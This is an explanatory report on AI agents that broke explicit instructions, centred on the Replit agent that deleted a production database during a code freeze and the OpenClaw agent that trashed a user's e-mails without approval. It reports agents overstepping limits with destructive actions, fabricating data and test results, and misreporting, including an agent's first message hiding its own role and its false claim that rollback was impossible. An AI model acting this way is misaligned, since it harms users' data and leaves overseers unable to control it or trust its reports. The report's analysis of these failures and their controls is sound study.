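# AI agents that broke their instructions, found out only after the damage

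## What counts as a late-discovered violation, and how the cases are known

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a period when he had forbidden any changes. He found out after the data was gone.

People have since reported similar incidents. They gave an AI agent access to files, mailboxes or accounts, explicitly told it what not to do, and learned from the damage that it had done it anyway. The incidents vary considerably in how much was lost and how well they were documented, so judging them requires some defined terms and attention to where the accounts come from.

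### Agents and the instructions they receive

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an e-mail, and carries them out through tools. A chatbot that suggests a command leaves the user to run it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented failures, treats this difference as a matter of degree, based on how much work the system does between one point of human involvement and the next.

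An agent works in a loop. The model reads the text it is given and chooses an action, then the program around the model carries out the action and adds the result to the text for the model to read next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for a coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again, without the user specifying any of these steps. According to Anthropic, a single task can chain dozens of actions, and the agent can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal.

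Instructions reach the model by three routes. The user types a message. A rules file holds standing instructions for a project ("run the tests before every commit"), and the program loads it at the start of each session. The company behind the product writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets out the model's role and limits. All three go into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Claude Code adds the rules file as a user message, according to Anthropic's glossary.

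An instruction given by any of these routes is text that the model reads, and by itself it blocks nothing. If a rules file forbids deleting files and the model generates a delete command anyway, the command runs unless some other part of the system stops it. Anthropic describes its rules files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may follow either of two conflicting instructions. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others". When the context window fills up, Claude Code also replaces earlier conversation with a shorter summary, a process called compaction, and detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost.

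Unlike an instruction in a prompt, a setting can block an action whatever the model generates. If the user gives Claude Code a deny rule for the delete command, the program blocks that command, and Anthropic states explicitly that the program, not the model, enforces such rules. Lecture slides from UT Austin classify enforced controls by what the agent can touch and when it must ask permission, neither of which a sentence in a prompt can enforce.

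Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is a copy for testing changes. A shop might test a new checkout page on staging so that a bug doesn't affect the real orders in production. This separation protects the orders only if an agent working on staging cannot reach production, which depends largely on credentials. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. If a developer puts a database password in a project file, for example, an agent that reads the file can use the password too. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, such as a password that lets it read the orders but not change them.

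An approval prompt is a request for a person to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's manual mode, these prompts appear before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions instead and blocks the risky ones. A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change code or data without permission, such as the week before Christmas at a retailer. If the freeze is stated only in the chat with an agent, it exists only as text in the context window, with no separate control to enforce it.

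### Violation, overreach and mistake

An instruction violation is an action that breaks an explicit limit set by the user or by the product's standing rules. Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked but that no explicit rule forbade. An agent can also make a mistake while staying within its instructions.

A single bug report can contain more than one of these. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code*, confirmed 547 safety failures among public issue reports about coding tools. In one of them a developer asked an agent to patch a live web service and told it to leave existing code alone and only add new code. The agent changed an existing configuration file, and the service failed to start. That was a violation. The agent also added a software library without checking that the library would run on the developer's platform, and the service crashed. Since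 the developer had allowed additions, the crash was an honest technical mistake, however costly. ("Honest" here means only that no rule stood in the way.)

For overreach, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, offer a request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are project documents, two are trash, and one is an old file with the only copy of the credentials for production. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Of the four agent products in their illustration, three deleted the credentials. Nobody had forbidden it, and the folder did get tidier. Qu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as one of authorization, separate from skill, and define an overeager action *op* like this:

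Overeager(*op*) ≡ *op* ∉ *A* ∧ (Δ<sub>write</sub> ≠ ∅ ∨ Δ<sub>read</sub> ∩ *R* ≠ ∅)

Here *A* is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. An action outside *A* counts if it changes anything on the system (Δ<sub>write</sub> is not empty) or reads from *R*, a list of sensitive places that the researchers fix in advance. Sensible people can disagree about what a prompt implicitly authorizes, such as what a request to tidy up allows. An explicit prohibition removes most of that disagreement, because it takes the forbidden action out of *A* whatever else the request might imply. This is a good reason to distinguish violations from overreach when weighing cases.

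A violation counts regardless of what the model was trying to achieve. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses "overeagerness" only for surprising, sometimes reckless actions that a model takes while pursuing the user's goals. It distinguishes this from scheming or sabotage, where the model's goals diverge from the user's. An agent that empties a protected table to make a test pass has broken the rule whether it was pursuing the user's goals or its own.

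A destructive command does not prove a violation either. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a team whose agents ran without approval prompts and could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there. A review found that these were scratch tables the developer had created shortly before and meant to rebuild, so the deletions were authorized and harmless. Salomon and colleagues propose checking each effect against the mandate, which consists of the user's instructions, tickets, policies and agreed exceptions. The evidence may indicate that the effect was authorized, indicate that it was not, or leave the question open. Open cases need review but do not count as violations.

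Published counts use different definitions from the one here. Wang and colleagues found "boundary violations" in 261 of their 695 incidents, but that label covers anything beyond what users understood they had delegated, whether or not it broke a rule. Al Hasan and Biswas's "constraint and instruction violation", at 221 of 547 reports, is closer to the definition used here, but it also includes agents that failed to do something the user had asked for.

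### From instruction to discovery

In each case, an agent receives an instruction, violates it, and causes damage before anyone finds out. The discovery gap is the time between the violation and when a person learns of it.

In a hypothetical case, a user tells an agent at 09:00 to leave the customer table alone. The agent empties the table at 14:10, and customers start to see errors two minutes later. At 16:40 the user reads a complaint and checks the table. The discovery gap is two and a half hours, but the discovery is late because it came after the damage, not because of the gap's length. If a deletion takes five seconds, discovering it after thirty is already late. A week-long gap may do no harm if someone can still undo the change.

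The gap ends only when a person learns what happened, so an unopened log or an error message that only the agent reads does not end it. The gap can be very long when damage builds up out of sight. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's reports, a developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for something that should have cost about $30. No spending limit appears in the published account, so this was probably not an instruction violation, but the same delay could follow one.

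The exact time between a violation and its discovery is hard to determine. A victim may know only that the data was there at the end of one session and missing at the start of the next, so the time between sessions is an upper bound. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin described a deletion that happened some time between the last session and when he wrote the post.

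### The evidence behind a case

Many accounts begin with the victim's posts, which appear quickly and often include screenshots. But the victim chooses what to show, and outsiders cannot inspect the session. The Register therefore wrote only that Lemkin's screenshots "appear to be" messages from Replit. Companies that issue statements may be able to examine the records on their own servers, but they also have a product to defend.

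Logs are better evidence of what an agent did. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, and a database can keep its own record of queries. Salomon and colleagues could clear the two agents because they had the settings, session records and query logs, which they do not release. Public reports rarely include such records, so Al Hasan and Biswas had trouble separating faults in the model from faults in the program around it. In a sample of 15 reports, they attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding program, and they call the result preliminary.

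The AI Incident Database, a public collection that groups reports by incident, held 1,505 records when Wang and colleagues copied it in June 2026. The database makes cases easy to find, but a listing there does not add evidence for a case. For example, its entry on the Replit deletion, Incident 1152, reproduces The Register's article, so the two count as one source. Wang and colleagues point out that the database does not record how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether anyone could undo the outcome. Both details would be useful for studying discovery gaps.

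### Why a confession explains little

After the damage, users tend to ask the agent why it acted as it did, and the answer often reads like a confession. Lemkin's agent, for example, described "a catastrophic error of judgement". The press readily quotes such statements, but they are weak evidence of what caused the behavior.

The model generates a confession the way it generates any other reply. It reads the context window, which by now includes the user's accusation, and produces a plausible continuation. It has no record of its reasons to look up. A commenter in the online discussion *AI chatbots don't know why they did it* argues that it would be extremely difficult for a model to replay its earlier computation inside the new one, even if some training pushed it to do so. The wording of the question also affects the confession. Goedecke observes in *Do not yell at the language model*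 that Lemkin went as far as asking the agent for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support staff. A model can also apologize for something it never did. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, from AI Weirdness, shows this with an invented conversation in which ChatGPT had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

An agent's confession can still be a useful lead, because someone can check the log for any command it mentions. Its account of motives can't be checked in the same way, and even its factual claims may be false. Lemkin's agent reported that a rollback (restoring an earlier version of the database) was impossible, but the rollback worked. Researchers can also be tempted to treat confessions as evidence of motive. Al Hasan and Biswas quote an agent's admission that it "tried to blame the user" while discussing what causes failures, although they say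 elsewhere that their terms describe output patterns and make no claim about intent.

Experiments give stronger evidence. When the chatbot Grok posted offensive material in July 2025, its maker, xAI, looked for the cause through ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behavior changed. xAI named the lines responsible in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). Outsiders cannot easily check that finding either, but it is based on comparing the system's behavior under different instructions.

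### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports for *The Agent Incident Registry*, a newer collection with stricter entry requirements. They merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Every record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that supports it.

The registry's central rule separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a real consequence, from demonstrated capability. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to a customer and filed the event as demonstrated, although a paper that the registry cites for it has "real-world" in its title. The Replit deletion counts as realized harm because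 data was actually lost. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, only 81 involved realized harm. In the full catalog, 92 records describe safety failures that no attacker triggered, the group where most instruction violations would belong, and 87 of those involved realized harm.

Kumar and colleagues also mark what a source does not establish. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on whether protective controls held or failed. Where a source doesn't describe a safeguard, the registry lists it as unknown rather than absent. The quotations show that a source made a claim but do not confirm its details. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first curator's labels, so the team reports no measure of independent agreement. The team discloses that its employer sells security products for agents.

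These collections can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents followed their instructions. Kumar and colleagues note that controls that work are seldom reported, and Wang and colleagues note that the public record may favor severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. Public cases therefore over-represent dramatic deletions. An agent that ignores a rule and renames a few variables doesn't make the news, and a company that restores its data from a backup within minutes has little reason to tell anyone. The collections also leave out violations that nobody has noticed yet, so the cases with the longest delays before discovery are missing.

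## Replit, July 2025: a production database deleted during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, who is not a programmer, founded SaaStr, which holds events and publishes advice for people who sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he tried to build a commercial web application by vibe coding, which means describing the software in plain English and letting an AI agent write the code. He used Replit, a website where an agent writes an app, tests it and puts it online. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from Lemkin's posts about the project on X, which he made nearly every day, often with screenshots of his chat with the agent.

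### From the first post to the freeze

Lemkin started using Replit on 10 July, according to the day-by-day summary of his posts in Rebholz's *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (2025). His first article about it, SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, published on 12 July, was enthusiastic. He had made a small practice app within hours, then begun a second one that he hoped to sell. After two and a half days and $200, he estimated that the second app was 5 to 10 percent finished. In *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, also from SaaStr, he later described it as a matchmaking service for founders and executives that drew on SaaStr's contacts.

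On 13 July the app stopped working. Rebholz reports that the agent had added fake people to the database while trying to fix problems and had overwritten the database "without asking". The next day Lemkin caught it making up data again. By 15 July he was isolating each day's changes to protect his earlier work. On 16 July he learned that the agent had produced test results from fixed values written into the code instead of the real data. When he challenged it, the agent's reply included the words "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin couldn't read code and had depended heavily on the test reports, so he had to click through the app himself to find out what worked.

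When the agent overwrote the database on 13 July, it was probably overreaching rather than breaking an instruction, since the accounts mention no rule against it at that point. The incident also showed, several days before the deletion, that the agent could replace the database's contents without approval.

Lemkin carried on. In a post quoted by The Register, he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and expected to spend $8,000 a month at that rate. He said he wasn't even angry about it. The next day he complained that the agent had spent all day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

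The published dates for these posts differ. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* counts 13 July as Day 4 and 17 July as Day 8, which fits a start on 10 July. So does LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces several posts with their dates. The Register's dates run one day later:

| Lemkin's post | Date in The Register | Date elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
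| "Day 7", on his spending | 17 July | 16 July, counting from 10 July |
| Fake data and reports all day | 18 July | 17 July (TechTarget) |
| The rollback worked | 19 July | 18 July (LatestLY) |

A time difference would explain this, because an evening post from California appears on the following day in Europe, Asia or Australia.

### How Lemkin found out

The agent probably deleted the production database late on Thursday 17 July. In his Day 9 post, dated 18 July, Lemkin wrote that he had got up early the day before despite the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages, and then the agent deleted the database. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* reports that Lemkin laid out the details that evening, while Rebholz describes him working into the early hours of Friday. Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s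 Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, places the deletion on Day 8, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places its discovery on Day 9.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code. He later returned to the project and found the records gone, according to a Fast Company article excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post. The agent's first message about the loss did not mention any action of its own. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent as writing that the system had worked at his last login, that the database now "appears empty", and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". From that message alone, Lemkin might have suspected a server fault or an intruder.

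The agent reported that it had run a command, `npm run db:push`, without his permission only after he became suspicious and questioned it. Tom's Hardware quotes one of his questions: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated nearly the same words. Its agreement adds little evidence, since the question already contained the accusation. The name of the command is more useful because it did not appear in the quoted question.

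The agent reported losing records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, and SaaStr later repeated these numbers in its own account. The agent rated the damage 95 out of 100 when asked. It also claimed to have destroyed months of work, and 80 Level put that in its headline, but Lemkin had started the project only about a week earlier. Lemkin said that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, and no source explains whether any of them were among the 1,206.

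The Stack also questioned the word "production", calling the app a quickly made pet project. Some weeks later, Lemkin confirmed in SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* that the app had still not shipped, so the loss fell on SaaStr and probably not on any customers. But Replit's chief executive called the deleted database the production database, and the contacts in it were business data that SaaStr wanted to keep.

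### What the command does to a database

`npm run` starts a script that the project has stored by name, in this case `db:push`. The agent mentioned Drizzle, a toolkit for connecting code to databases, in its message, so the script most likely ran Drizzle's push command.

A database has a structure, called its schema, and contents. The schema sets out which tables exist and which columns each table has, and the contents are the rows in those tables. In a Drizzle project the developer also writes the intended schema in a code file. As Drizzle describes it in its manual, the push command works in four steps:

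1. It reads the schema file in the code.
2. It reads the schema of the actual database.
3. It compares the two and generates the SQL statements (database commands) that would make the database match the code.
4. It runs those statements on the database.

Suppose the executives table has columns for name, e-mail and phone number, and the agent has removed the phone number from the schema file. A push would then generate a statement to drop the phone column, along with every phone number in it. If the agent had removed the whole table from the file, the push could drop the table and all its rows. Drizzle has an option to print the planned statements without running them. Another option automatically accepts statements that lose data, which implies that a person would normally have to accept them. Nobody has published the project's script, so it is unknown whether it used automatic acceptance.

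The push compares schemas, not row counts, so it changes nothing if a table has the right columns but someone has deleted all 1,206 rows.

### The uncertain order of events

According to the messages quoted by 80 Level, taken together, the agent queried the database and got empty results. It "panicked" and ran the push, assuming this would be safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". The push destroyed all the production data.

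This account has two problems. If the queries came back empty because the records were already gone, the push could not have deleted them. And if Drizzle really found no changes, it had no statements to run.

The rows may have disappeared before the push while the tables remained, which would explain both the empty query results and Drizzle's report of no changes. In that case the push was harmless and something earlier deleted the data, possibly another command by the agent, which had already overwritten the database on 13 July. Alternatively, the data may still have been there, and the queries came back empty for some other reason, such as a faulty connection. The push may then have deleted the records, but Drizzle's "No changes detected" would be hard to explain unless the agent misreported it. The agent may also have run more than one command, since one of its messages refers to "database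 commands".

Lemkin discovered the deletion after the data was gone, but how long after is unclear. In another message, the agent said that he "immediately" responded with "No" and "Stop", but too late. If so, he was watching when the command ran and found out within seconds. But in his own post, he suspected that the data had been deleted between his last session and the current one, in which case the gap could have been as long as the time he was away. He may have come back to an empty database and then watched the agent run a push that made no difference.

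The word "panicked" doesn't help settle the order of events, because it comes from the agent's confession. Such quotations also change when retold. In the *LIVE Complete Guide*, Lemkin later gives what he calls the exact message, in which the agent panicked when the database appeared empty and "deleted everything". That version opens with "JFC", which is missing from the message 80 Level quotes but appears in Lemkin's own post about the rollback.

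Replit's statement is stronger evidence that the agent was responsible, because the company had a commercial interest in finding another explanation. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". But Masad did not identify the command or the time, and The Stack noted that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the entire sequence either. Replit's later post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, names Lemkin's case and describes the fixes. Nobody appears to have published a log or post-mortem that establishes the order of events. Counting the rows before and after each session would have narrowed down when the records disappeared.

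### The instruction and the eleven warnings

In its messages, the agent quoted the freeze instruction from replit.md, the project's rules file, as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports a second instruction, to show all proposed changes before making them. Both wordings come from screenshots of the agent's replies, so they are reliable only if the agent quoted the rules correctly. Lemkin's complaints about ignored freezes support them, and deleting the data without permission would have broken either rule. The case therefore counts as an instruction violation, even though the exact wording of the instruction is in doubt.

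Many retellings say Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the sources disagree on what the warnings were about, so the number shouldn't be used as a count of freeze instructions. The Register takes the remark from a video in which Lemkin went through the agent's other errors, and places it directly after mentioning the 4,000 fictional people, which suggests he had told the agent eleven times not to invent data. SaaStr's account ties the eleven warnings to unauthorized code changes during the freeze. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* says he ordered a freeze at least a dozen times. SaaStr's account would normally be the best guide to what Lemkin meant, but he may not have written all of it, since the article switches between "our" database and "his executive database".

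### Why the freeze did not hold

The freeze was a written instruction to the agent, given in the chat and the rules file. Replit had no setting at the time that let Lemkin talk to the agent while preventing it from changing anything. SaaStr lists the lack of such a planning-only mode among the main causes of the incident.

After the rollback, Lemkin resumed work and tried again to impose a freeze. On 20 July, the date The Register gives, he posted that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit. The agent violated the freeze again seconds later, in his first exchange with it that day. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test (a check on one small piece of code) without deleting a database.

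Software teams normally enforce a freeze through permissions, for example by blocking all new releases until a manager lifts the block. Lemkin had no comparable control over the agent on Replit. Andrew Cornwall, a Forrester analyst quoted by TechTarget, advised companies not to rely on AI guardrails alone and to use the controls that professional developers already know.

The agent was able to destroy live records during the freeze because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and live use. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a Replit engineering post, that sharing one database made changes simpler. With two databases, a developer who adds a column must add it to both, and must time the second change to match the release of the new code. A single database spares beginners this work, but every experiment then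 runs on the real records. SaaStr concedes that its team had never imagined that development and live use would share a database. If Replit had used separate databases, a destructive command in the development session would have hit test data, and Lemkin would have kept his contacts even though the agent broke the freeze.

### The rollback that the agent called impossible

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed all database versions and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both claims were false. Neon hosted Replit's databases, and two months earlier its *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had announced that users could return an app and its database to any earlier checkpoint. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* also lists the database's schema and data among the things each checkpoint preserves.

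Lemkin initially believed the agent, and 80 Level quotes him as saying he would never trust Replit again. He then tried the rollback anyway, and it worked, on 18 or 19 July depending on the source. The false claim seems to have delayed recovery by up to a day. It could have done far more harm, since he might have given up on the data or started over. SaaStr writes that the claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Some coverage left out the recovery, and CPO Magazine called the deletion irrevocable.

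The rollback may also have made the incident harder to reconstruct. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, it discarded later changes to the database and returned the agent's conversation to the earlier point. Replit may have a fuller record on its servers.

Masad said the agent made the false claim because it lacked access to the proper internal documentation. This is plausible, since a model without the documentation could still generate a confident answer about a feature, especially in a conversation about a total loss. Lemkin called the claim a lie, but a false answer does not establish that the model had the correct information and concealed it.

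Some critics put much of the blame on Lemkin. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering "any database changes", and suggested that he had accepted the agent's answer because he hadn't read the manual. flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* made the same criticism. Lemkin partly agreed. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's claim and found it was wrong. He later admitted that he had kept no manual backups.

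The criticism is fair about recovery, but reading the guide would not have prevented the deletion. The guide was also less clear than the critics suggest. The passage quoted by The Stack ends with the statement that rollback affects "your entire development environment", and someone who had just lost a production database could reasonably doubt that this included the production database. Replit also advertised its service to people with no coding skills, who could be expected to ask the agent whether it did.

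### Replit's fixes

Masad replied publicly on 20 July. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. LatestLY's report of the reply adds that he had contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, offered help and promised a refund. He announced these changes:

- Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, and staging environments would follow.
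- The agent would have to search Replit's documentation, so that it could give correct answers about features such as rollback.
- Replit would build a planning or chat-only mode, in which users could discuss a project without risking the code.

He also pointed to the existing backups and a one-click restore of the whole project. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!", according to Tom's Hardware.

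Tessl reports that the separate databases arrived on Monday, 21 July. Replit first offered them in beta, and only for new apps. In its release notes for 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now access the documentation and that a redesigned database screen made it easier to distinguish development from production. Replit (2025) released Plan mode in early September, about seven weeks after the deletion.

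Lemkin stayed a Replit customer. He later wrote on SaaStr's site that he had built more than ten production apps by vibe coding and had given a talk at Replit about it. He therefore had a continuing relationship with the company when he wrote his later accounts, though he still described the original project as a disaster.

### How databases and recovery work now

Every Replit app now uses two databases, and Replit states in its manual that the agent cannot modify the production one. This restriction does not depend on the model following an instruction. For most apps, the agent can still read production data, but only through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes.

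Changes made with the agent can still reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app. If the agent has deleted a column from the development database, publishing deletes the same column from production. Replit uses Drizzle's toolkit for this step too, but a person now has to approve the changes. The publishing screen flags those that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production first. The user still has to read the warnings carefully, because renaming a table without confirming the rename when asked deletes the data in it.

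In Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the app and its copy used the same database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, long after the original problem had ended.

Separating the development and production databases has made recovery more complicated. In July 2025 one rollback could restore Lemkin's code and data together, because the production data was in the development database. Checkpoint rollback now restores only the code, the development database and the agent's memory. Replit provides point-in-time recovery for the production database, which by default can be returned to any second within the past seven days. Users can shorten that window or turn the feature off, and some plans allow 28 days. Users on paid plans can also schedule daily backups.

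Under the default settings, a user who notices a deletion after two days can still recover the data. If the user has cut the recovery window to six hours, they need a daily backup to do so. A restore replaces all the live data with the earlier version, so any orders or sign-ups made after that version disappear from the live database.

### Lemkin's objection

In its account, SaaStr welcomes most of the fixes but objects that they still don't "truly enforce code freezes". Separate databases protect the production records, but a freeze usually covers the code too, which the agent can still edit. A planning mode prevents edits only while the user stays in it. If Lemkin wanted the agent to repair the login page and leave the payment page frozen, he would have to leave planning mode and again rely on an instruction in the prompt to protect the payment page.

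Replit has also changed its planning feature since its release. In an earlier version of the manual, Replit described a Plan toggle and promised that the agent would not change the user's files while it was on. By June 2026, Replit's *Plan vs build mode* described planning as something users ask for in plain language, "without a separate mode", with an optional `/plan` shortcut. Replit advises users who want a plan without implementation to say so explicitly. The software may still block edits when someone uses the shortcut, but a user who follows that advice in the chat is relying on a typed instruction, as Lemkin did.

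## OpenClaw, February 2026: e-mails deleted against an instruction to wait for approval

Summer Yue also relied on a typed instruction when she let an AI agent sort her e-mail in February 2026. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini, and takes orders through a messaging app. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) notes that the first line of OpenClaw's website offered to clear the user's inbox. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had acknowledged that the software was unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

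### What happened in the mailbox

Yue first tried the agent on a small test mailbox, which she called her toy inbox. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it worked well there for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox too, telling it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

The agent began trashing and archiving e-mails without asking. Yue could see its commands in the chat on her phone as it worked. A comment in one command read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for e-mails on the agent's keep list. According to Willison's description of her screenshots, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing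 commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed every OpenClaw process on it, which ended the deletions.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) puts it at more than 200 e-mails, the agent later wrote "hundreds", and Goldman reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. Goldman's account is probably an exaggeration, since the command quoted above spared recent mail and the keep list. The agent moved e-mails to the trash or the archive rather than erasing them. Gmail, the service named in its commands, normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored most of it, though it is unclear whether she did.

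Nearly everything known about the case comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as "reported" by her. She called the incident a "rookie mistake" and had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her professionally.

### How compaction can remove an instruction

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. According to the *Compaction* page of OpenClaw's manual, the program summarizes older messages, saves the summary in the session's transcript and keeps recent messages as they are. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer reads the older part.

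An example with invented numbers shows how compaction can remove a rule. Developers measure a context window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose compaction starts at 80,000 tokens, the system prompt and tool descriptions take 10,000, and each e-mail takes 500. The user's instruction comes first and takes about 20. The window reaches the threshold after 140 e-mails.

| In the context window | Tokens before compaction | Tokens after compaction |
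|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| User's instruction | 20 | none, unless the summary repeats it |
| First 100 e-mails | 50,000 | 1,000 (the summary) |
| Latest 40 e-mails | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | about 80,000 | about 31,000 |

The summary might read: "The user wants the inbox cleaned up. Of 100 e-mails reviewed, keep 22, archive 31 and delete 47." This accurately describes the work so far but leaves out the instruction to wait. When the model works from this summary on its next turn, deleting the 47 e-mails looks like the obvious next step.

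A large mailbox also increases the risk, because each compaction could lose the rule. In this example, 98 more e-mails fit before the next compaction, which summarizes the previous summary along with the newer mail. If one summary drops the rule, later summaries have no text from which to restore it. A mailbox of 5,000 e-mails would need 50 compactions. If each had a 98 percent chance of keeping the rule, independently of the others, the rule would survive all 50 with a probability of 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 percent.

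### Yue's diagnosis and the agent's statement

The explanation that the agent lost the instruction comes from Yue. No published log confirms it, although several news reports, including The Daily Star's, present it as an established fact. The evidence may well exist, because OpenClaw users could open the full transcripts of their sessions at the time. The summary in Yue's transcript would show whether the instruction to wait was still there when the deletions began. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at the Mobile World Congress in March and called for audits that trace an agent's actions from start to finish. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for Yue's inbox.

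Yue had doubts about part of the explanation. Another user suggested that she might have told the agent elsewhere to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find. She added that she might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out yet.

The agent's work on other accounts may also have contributed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue added the real inbox while the agent was already archiving old mail from those accounts. If so, the conversation contained examples of the agent moving mail with her permission. A summary that mixed the accounts together could have made that permission appear to cover the new inbox. This would still be a failure of compaction, but one that blurred the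 rule's scope rather than simply dropping the rule.

After the deletions, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken at face value, this reply contradicts her diagnosis that the agent had lost the instruction.

The reply doesn't show whether compaction had removed the rule, because Yue's question repeated it and the model had just read it again when it answered. As with the Replit agent's confession, the reply is about equally likely whether the rule had been lost or had stayed in the context window throughout. Either way, the deletions count as an instruction violation, because Yue had given the rule and had not withdrawn it.

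### Noticing without being able to stop

In the Replit case, the agent reported that Lemkin typed "Stop" too late. Yue had more time because her agent was working through the inbox in batches, and she noticed the violation while it was under way. The deletions still continued for at least three minutes after her first question, and stopping them sooner would have saved mail. Discovering a violation early limits the damage only if the person also has a working way to stop the agent.

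OpenClaw did have a way to stop a run without consulting the model. Before a later code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program halted the run if the whole message was the command `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. Capital letters made no difference, but extra words prevented a match, and people in a hurry tend to add words for emphasis. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match, and neither did Yue's other two orders. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters later told her a plain "stop" would have worked.

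The program treated messages that did not match as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's January 2026 manual, the program by default collected messages that arrived while the agent was busy and passed them to the model together once the current run had ended. If Yue was using the default, the model received none of her orders while it was deleting her mail, and headlines that describe the agent as ignoring her would be misleading. Her settings are not public, though, and OpenClaw also offered a mode that delivered messages during a run.

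Yue's remaining option was to reach the computer, which was close enough to run to. If she had been on a train with only her phone and had not known the exact word, the agent could have kept going until it had deleted all the older mail.

### Why the test mailbox was weak evidence

Yue wrote that she had become overconfident because the workflow had succeeded on the toy inbox for weeks. If she is right that compaction removed the instruction, those weeks revealed almost nothing about that risk. In the example above, a test mailbox of 40 e-mails would bring the context window to 30,000 tokens, far below the threshold for compaction. The instruction would therefore stay in the context window on every run, even over a year of testing.

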